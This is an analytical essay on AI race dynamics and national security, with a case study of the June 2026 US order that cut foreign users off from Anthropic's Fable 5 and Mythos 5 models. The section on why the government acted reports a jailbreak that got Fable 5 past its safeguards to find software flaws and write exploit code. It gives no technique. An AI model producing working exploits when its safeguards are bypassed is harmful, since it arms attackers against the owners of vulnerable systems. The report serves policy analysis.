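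Governments' beliefs can matter as much as the truth. In 1914 Europe's generals expected attacking armies to win quickly, so governments hurried to mobilise. But machine guns and trenches held up the armies on the western front for most of four years.

### Does AI make attack easier?

Nobody knows yet what military abilities AI will give a state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* collects the main worries. AI might help attackers invent biological weapons. It might also find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on for retaliation, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. A state with either of those last two abilities could attack a nuclear power with much less fear of retaliation.

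The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming strike, one that destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used, possible. He makes his case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. He argues that nobody can rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. In his view, even a state that AI had made far richer couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

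That argument is strong for nuclear powers, but it reassures only them and the allies who trust their protection. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons and have to worry about drones, missiles and cyberattacks, and nobody has shown whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in these areas. Another contributor to the collection, Karl Mueller, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike may still act on that belief.

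### Can outsiders tell what an AI project is for?

AI also makes it hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, which is Jervis's other test. A model that finds security holes for a bank to fix can also find them for an attacker. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and that states use AI throughout their economies and armed forces. An inspector checking that a model had no military use would need access to many secrets.

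Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres and use chips that inspectors could identify, though they note that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

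Their exception looks doubtful even without that change. The largest data centres already belong to companies that train commercial models, and most research compute goes to experiments that outsiders never see. A satellite can show that a site is huge, but not whether the next model trained there will be used to write software or plan a war. Frontier AI therefore fails the second test for now, and how bad the dilemma gets depends on whether attack turns out to be easier than defence.

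### Fear of attack

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that applies AI to military data and helps select targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That figure doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI, since the United States also had many aircraft and missiles in the region.

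One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

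Maven may have let a powerful air force attack faster than its enemy could respond, or it may have helped that air force make a terrible mistake faster. Either possibility gives a defence ministry reason to worry if its country could be a target.

However, fear of attack pushes a state towards military AI more than towards frontier research. Some drones in Ukraine can follow a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, using software that runs on small, cheap chips. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 rather than develop its own. A state can therefore address much of this fear without developing a frontier model, though having the best model will matter more if language models like Claude become central to planning and targeting.

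### Fear of domination

A state might never attack and still become so strong that others have to do as it says. Mueller lists four things that believers in AGI expect it to give its owner:

- military and cyber power that others can't defend against
- protection against attack, including a large nuclear strike
- economic growth so fast that it changes the balance of power
- tools for manipulating an enemy's politics

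Some Americans have said openly that they want such an advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal, so the phrase will probably worry the Russian and Chinese governments.

Offers to share can cause the same fear. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. According to work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

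Joining the race is only one response to this fear. Mueller examines preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's AI project by sabotage, cyberattack, assassination or missiles. A government that expects to lose the race might find that easier than competing. China might instead let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy what they did and put it to better use. That would be a reasonable plan, since China has stayed only about eight months behind.

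Fear of domination probably does not motivate many governments yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. Katzke and Futerman think AI would give a decisive military advantage only if capability jumped very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. So whether an eight-month lead would be enough for such an advantage depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development, and estimates of this vary widely.

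### Fear of being cut off

A state may worry about losing access to AI that its companies, hospitals and armed forces depend on, even if it trusts the leader never to attack it. This fear can push allies as well as rivals to join the race. In June 2026, the United States cut off all foreign users of two Anthropic models, including those in allied countries. A supplier that restricts exports for its own safety can make its customers less safe even if it means them no harm, which creates a security dilemma without a military threat from either side.

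Britain had a similar experience with nuclear weapons. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the sharing of nuclear secrets even with wartime partners. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. The cut-off was one reason, along with fear of the Soviet Union and a wish to remain a great power. Britain joined the nuclear arms race even though it was about as close an ally as the United States had. The United States resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958, once Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb too.

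How much a cut-off would hurt a state depends on what it could use instead. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a country with enough chips would lose months of progress rather than lose AI altogether. The loss could be greater in cyber-defence, because the open-weight model Kimi K3 did far worse than the top American models in July's test of cyberattack ability. A country defending its networks with such a model might face attackers with a much better one.

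### A rule for joining

A simple rule can show how these fears might turn into a decision. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration. A state joins the race when:

p · L > c + r

Here p is the chance that other states race (not the exponent from the growth equation), L is what the state would lose if they raced and left it behind, c is the cost of joining, and r is the extra risk of an accident that the state takes on by joining. With L = 10, c = 2 and r = 1, joining is worthwhile once p is above 0.3. A government could therefore decide to join even if it thinks that probably nobody else will race.

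Each state that joins may also make the next one more likely to join. Suppose four states all face a loss of 10 but have different costs, p starts at 0.35, and each new joiner raises p by 0.1.

| State | c + r | Joins if p is above | p when it decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | joins |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | joins |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | joins |
| D | 7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | stays out |

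B and C would have stayed out if A had. If p had started at 0.25, nobody would have joined, so a small difference in how worried governments are initially can decide whether three states join or none do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same mechanism to argue against racing, since a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race and so helps create the danger it fears.

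The increase of 0.1 is the weakest part of the example. A Chinese project would certainly change what Washington expects, but a Dutch one might not change it at all. If both leaders are going to race regardless, p is already close to 1, so another state joining can't raise it much.

The rule also assumes that joining saves a state from the whole loss, but most states can't reach the frontier. Suppose that joining recovers only a share f of the loss. The condition then becomes:

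p · f · L > c + r

With the original numbers, no state with f below 0.3 should join. A state that recovers a fifth of its loss, for example, gains at most 2 by joining and gives up 3, so it should stay out even if it is certain that others will race.

The share f depends on what the state fears. A national model a year behind the frontier could keep ministries and hospitals running after a cut-off, so it might recover a good part of that loss. It would be almost useless against a state with overwhelming military power. A programme that doesn't aim for the frontier can also cost much less. If a modest programme costs 0.4, adds 0.1 of risk and recovers a fifth of the loss, it is worth building once p is above 0.25. By this reasoning, a middle power that fears a cut-off should build something modest, while one that fears domination has little to gain from building at all.

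### How dangerous is a race once it starts?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

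A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety:

s = μ/(e · n), or 1 if that is smaller

More teams mean less safety because cutting corners harms a team only if it wins, and each team wins with probability 1/n. The table below uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ = 1. That value is arbitrary, so the table shows whether the risk rises or falls and isn't a forecast.

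| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every column, the risk rises with more teams and with more enmity, with one exception. When capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

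Information also makes things worse in the table, compared with none. The reason in the last column is that the leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how surely a small lead wins. In the older model the top score always wins. They gave the state behind a chance by making state 1's probability of winning:

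e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and k is a state's capability minus its safety. The number m measures how decisive a lead in k is. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time if m = 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m = 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and relax, while others find that they are close and cut back on safety. In the paper's main example, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge does when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6.

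Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, and then found out that the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, most states that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have not tried to catch up with the nuclear powers, because everyone knows how far behind they would start. This account is quite incomplete, since both countries ran secretive nuclear programmes under military rule, but it fits the joining rule that a state with no hope of reaching the front has little reason to enter.

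### Would states rather hold back together?

Both of these models assume a race and describe how careful the racers will be. Other researchers ask whether states would prefer not to race, and much of their debate is about two standard games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it suspects the other will race.

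Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic for the state that built it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A rational state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

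In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should race only if it is more than 89 per cent sure that the other will, compared with 30 per cent under the joining rule above. The thresholds differ only because the payoffs differ. Katzke and Futerman chose payoffs that make even winning alone a poor result, because that follows from the three dangers they describe.

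Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of disaster vary and work out when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI fully safe. C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give three outcomes:

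- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

This changes when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.3, twice the advantage that racing gives over pausing, the leader will win about 95 per cent of the time if both pause, so it has no reason to take risks. The leader's pause lets the follower raise its own chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent by racing, and the follower does so unless C is above about 3.9.

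Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that surveys and government action since 2023 show growing concern about losing control of AI. But the pause in their model is a mild one. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, so neither has to give up its chance of building it. A ban lasting decades would be harder to accept.

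### Which assumption makes the difference?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the dispute to one comparison. Let A be the value of getting to AGI first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a state still comes first if it develops AGI carefully while the other hurries. Hurrying creates a danger that costs both states d. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if:

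(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > d

If d is larger, both states can hold back, and neither has a reason to start racing while the other holds back. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. The states are stuck in a race if they think the harm from the danger, d, is 20, but can avoid one if they think it is 30.

The models differ mainly in how large that danger is compared with the prize. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, assume that a disaster is never worse than a victory by the most hated rival, which limits how much a state can lose by being reckless. Roussel and colleagues assume that a disaster can be far worse than defeat, which makes holding back attractive. Katzke and Futerman treat losing control of AI and falling under a rival's power as equally bad, but reach a similar result by arguing that a race makes disaster much more likely.

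Katzke and Futerman's case has a weak point here, because a decisive military advantage makes the prize, A − B, enormous, which by itself favours racing. Their conclusion follows only if a race makes disaster likely enough to outweigh that prize, and that depends on a judgement about the technology, which can't be derived from game theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people overestimate what the winner would gain. If they are right, a fairly modest danger is enough to make restraint sensible.

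Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accounting for risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation. Even then, each state has to be able to check what the other is doing, which is hard because AI does so badly on Jervis's second test.

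None of these models describes a middle power deciding whether to enter the race. All but the one by Armstrong and colleagues have two players who are already competing, usually with the United States and China in mind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closer because it looks at states that are behind. It finds that if the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Most middle powers fit that description. They could still add to the danger by making the leaders more nervous, but they are unlikely to take the biggest risks themselves.

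### What people do in experiments and games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. After five rounds, the game had a one in five chance of ending each round, so players did not know when it would end.

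The researchers found that the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. This is the step in the joining rule where one state's entry raises p for the next. They found the pattern when they looked beyond their two original predictions, neither of which held. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that cautious people would choose safe development more often.

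The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players more careful only if both had just played safe, and this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. These patterns came from a search after the main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The players also could not stay out of the race, whereas most governments must decide whether to join.

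Simulation games are more realistic but less controlled. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies, deciding over several rounds what to research, whom to make deals with and when to release new systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 of these games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game world, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on cooperation between rivals. Players reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could wipe out a rival's lead by stealing its work.

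These are the impressions of people who ran the games, and there was no comparison group. The rules also assume that AI will become extremely powerful and that haste is dangerous, so it isn't surprising that racing turned out badly. The finding about agreements is more informative because the rules didn't force players to make or break deals. But the players knew the game had no lasting consequences, whereas a real government that trusted the wrong rival could not start over.

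## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order covered close allies as well as China and Russia. If fear of being cut off makes states join the AI race, their responses to the order should show it.

### From Mythos Preview to the shutdown

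In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. By June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Kerry (2026) recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats were already unhappy that the programme had started with only American participants.

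On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Canada's government also gained access that month, and the EU agreed terms for its cybersecurity agency.

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same model with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

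The government's directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive applied to all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, while its other models kept running.

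Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown a day later. Time zones probably explain the difference, since the 90 minutes ran out just before midnight in London and after midnight in Paris.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates this to 30 June, but Fatimah reported it on 27 June, so Anthropic's date of 26 June must be right.

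Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls on both Anthropic models in a letter dated 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the controls had lasted 18 days by the date of the letter. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when Fable 5 came back.

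### Why the government acted, and why Anthropic objected

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. The Commerce Department's letter instead cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but did not explain what those services could do with the models.

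Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If that is right, then at least for the abilities Amazon reported, the order withheld nothing that China didn't already have. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that had raised the alarm misleading.

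Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and set out in law. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything. To settle the dispute, it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. According to Lutnick's letter, the company promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

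### Is using a model an export?

The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein. It imposed the restriction with an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

The law is fairly clear about a model's weights, which are a file that someone could send abroad. But a person in Paris who uses Fable 5 never receives the weights, only the model's answers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreign remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

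The government could argue that a model's answers reveal its abilities, since a foreign developer can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, at least for foreigners inside the United States. The export rules that apply to them exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. An American company sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

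A court victory would give foreign users only limited protection, because OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order says that this is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the outcome as de facto licensing.

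Many Europeans called the directive a "kill switch" aimed at them, but Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. No American law gave them an obvious way to force that, so they used export controls, which restrict access by nationality. The United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s while Americans used it freely at home.

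This convincingly explains what happened on 12 June, when Americans lost the models too. It doesn't explain 26 June nearly as well, because the government then restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations but not for allied ones. Christakis also accepts that the dependence is real.

### What politicians said they feared

Most politicians who reacted were worried about being cut off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe can't keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just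 accept this".

Some critics exaggerated the immediate damage. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, complained that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, but the model had been available for only three days.

Fear of attack came up less often, and mainly in Britain. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the best models were going into drones, anti-drone systems and cybersecurity, and that these now decide who wins wars. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said sovereignty was now "more about code than cannons". Both worried that a cut-off would leave Britain facing some other enemy without the best tools, but neither suggested that the United States itself would attack. France took a similar position at the G7 summit in Evian on 15–17 June. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes French concern both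 about attackers using these models and about allies not having them to protect water, energy and health networks.

There was some fear of domination too. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the French left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

Rennolds's Euronews article *'Wake-up call'* collected reactions from seven European politicians, and only Tugendhat mentioned warfare. Rennolds selected the reactions, so the proportion means little. It matters more that only one of the seven, the French Europe minister Benjamin Haddad, held a post in a national government. The other six could more easily demand a national AI model because they would not have to find the money for it.

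### How much of the response was new money?

Several plans that people now connect with the cut-off predate it. The EU published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, and Britain announced its AI hardware plan in early June. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) treats the shutdown as a "warning shot" when discussing the British announcements. That is a fair argument for carrying out the plans, but the shutdown can't be the reason ministers announced them.

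| Response | Date in 2026 | Money | Connection with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | April | £500 million | None, as it came first |
| EU sovereignty package | 3 June | Target of €422 billion, financing unsettled | None, as it came first |
| Proposals for an Indian AI fund | mid-June | $5 billion a year | Direct, but only a proposal |
| Indian support for over 12 AI projects | mid-June | From an existing programme | Uncertain |
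| G7 talks on "trusted partners" | 15–17 June | None | Direct |
| EU plan on cybersecurity and AI | July | – | Probable |

In India, there were calls for far more AI spending than the government had approved. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports calls for a $5 billion annual fund. *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (Business Today, 2026) presents the government's shortlist of projects alongside the ban, but the money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) that the cabinet had already approved in 2024.

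Even the money promised first may arrive slowly. The European Commission had not confirmed who would pay for its package (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Britain's fund had invested in three start-ups by late July (EMEA Finance, *The UK government bets big on AI*, 2026).

France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart has also chosen a European supplier. The German Marshall Fund treats these decisions as part of a move towards home-grown systems for national security. But German media had reported in April that the country's armed forces would not give Palantir contracts, so this distrust predated the directive. By 16 June, Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion. The shutdown may have helped it with investors, though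 a funding round of that size usually takes longer than four days to arrange.

So there is little sign that governments committed public money because of the cut-off. This tally is incomplete, because many governments write their budgets in the autumn and budgets rarely state which event prompted each item, so some later spending may be partly a response to the cut-off. The cut-off also ended before most parliaments could have voted on anything, and a year without the best American models might have produced a very different response.

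Governments immediately asked for access. At the G7's opening dinner, delegates and Lutnick discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The EU's July plan includes ways to secure access to advanced models and to evaluate them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to share compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sharing compute comes closer to joining the race than asking for access does.

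European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted huge joint investment, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). In Asia, Ito (2026) argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* that a country gains more from being able to choose between many models and combine them than from owning one.

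### How long does this kind of distrust last?

Kerry thinks the US government repeated a 2013 mistake in 2026 by treating allies as adversaries. He was acting commerce secretary in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked files about its surveillance. One slide showed the logos of American internet companies, and a press report wrongly claimed that the NSA was tapping directly into their central servers. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers started looking for alternatives, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet.

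The Obama administration tried to repair the damage. It declassified many documents, and in 2014 it gave foreigners some protection from surveillance. Even so, the EU's highest court struck down the arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, and it is reviewing the current one. The distrust has therefore lasted 13 years, although Kerry says anger at social media companies and their power has added to it.

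It has changed European law more than European buying habits. Nolan cites official figures showing that the EU still relies on foreign countries for 70 per cent of its cloud computing. If the June 2026 cutoff follows the same pattern, European politicians will still be bringing it up in the late 2030s while most European companies continue to use American models.

One precedent is weak evidence, and there is reason to expect more customers to leave this time. The Snowden files revealed spying but did not interrupt anyone's service, whereas a company that loses access to a model has a practical reason to keep a second supplier. That supplier could be Chinese rather than European. ORF Middle East, a think tank, had already argued in May that Chinese open-weight models were good enough for most business tasks and much cheaper. A company that switches to one becomes less dependent on Washington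 without its government joining the race.

The American response has also been less open than it was in 2014. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted in July that the government had not published the procedures and standards for reviewing new models. Without them, allied governments could not tell what would lead Washington to cut them off again.

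## Which states have joined, and does their joining strengthen the leaders?

Governments had begun building their own AI well before June 2026. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks projects outside the United States and China that use public money for domestic compute, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index lists one project for January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries for mid-2026. Totals differ between versions of the index, and an earlier one had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

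Most of these countries have barely started, and two-fifths of them back only one project each. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

Even these sums are unreliable, because they mix money governments have spent with money they have only talked about. For example, the index puts the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud at $3.54 billion. The cloud has a little over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would cost roughly $200 million with their servers. The index's figure equals 13 billion dirhams, the budget of Abu Dhabi's whole digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, so most of it probably pays for other things.

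### What governments are paying for

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* points out that politicians use "sovereignty" for anything from a language model to a chip factory. The table below sorts some of the main programmes by what they are meant to produce. The dollar figures are approximate.

| Programme | Announced | Money | Aim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | June 2026 | Target of €422 billion ($490 billion) over ten years | Triple data-centre capacity, make more chips | Data centres, chokepoint |
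| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | December 2024 | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) | Computing for Canadian researchers and companies | Data centres |
| Saudi Arabia's Humain | May 2025 | No agreed total | 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 | Data centres |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | 2025 | Part of $3.54 billion | AI services for government | Data centres |
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | 104 billion rupees (just over $1 billion) | Cheap computing, models in Indian languages | Data centres, national model |
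| South Korea's foundation model project | August 2025 | 530 billion won ($380 million) | Reach 95 per cent of the leading models' performance | National model, near the frontier |
| Japan's support for a domestic AI developer | December 2025 | About ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) planned over five years | A model with a trillion parameters, for industry and robots | National model |
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | April 2026 | £500 million ($670 million) | Invest in British start-ups | Mixed |
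| Britain's purchase guarantee for AI chips | November 2025 | Up to £100 million ($130 million) | Give British chip designers a first customer | Chokepoint |
| Japan's chipmaker Rapidus | 2022 | About ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion) by 2025 | Make advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027 | Chokepoint |

Data centres make up 59 per cent of all the projects in the index, and 80 per cent of those that governments started in the first half of 2026. A ministry can buy one from foreign suppliers within a few years, whereas building a good model takes a team that most countries don't have. South Korea agreed in October 2025 to take more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 of them for the government. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the whole order would be more than half of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but the chips will go to several owners, including a carmaker, over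 a number of years.

The EU's package is by far the largest in the table and the least certain. Nolan explains that it depends on two proposed laws, one for semiconductors and one for cloud computing and AI. Under the draft rules, only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened its buy-European rules under pressure from Washington.

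### How close do the national models come to the frontier?

South Korea has the most ambitious target for a model. Its government picked five teams in August 2025 and plans to eliminate the weaker ones in rounds. SK Telecom, which leads one of the teams, has since released A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters.

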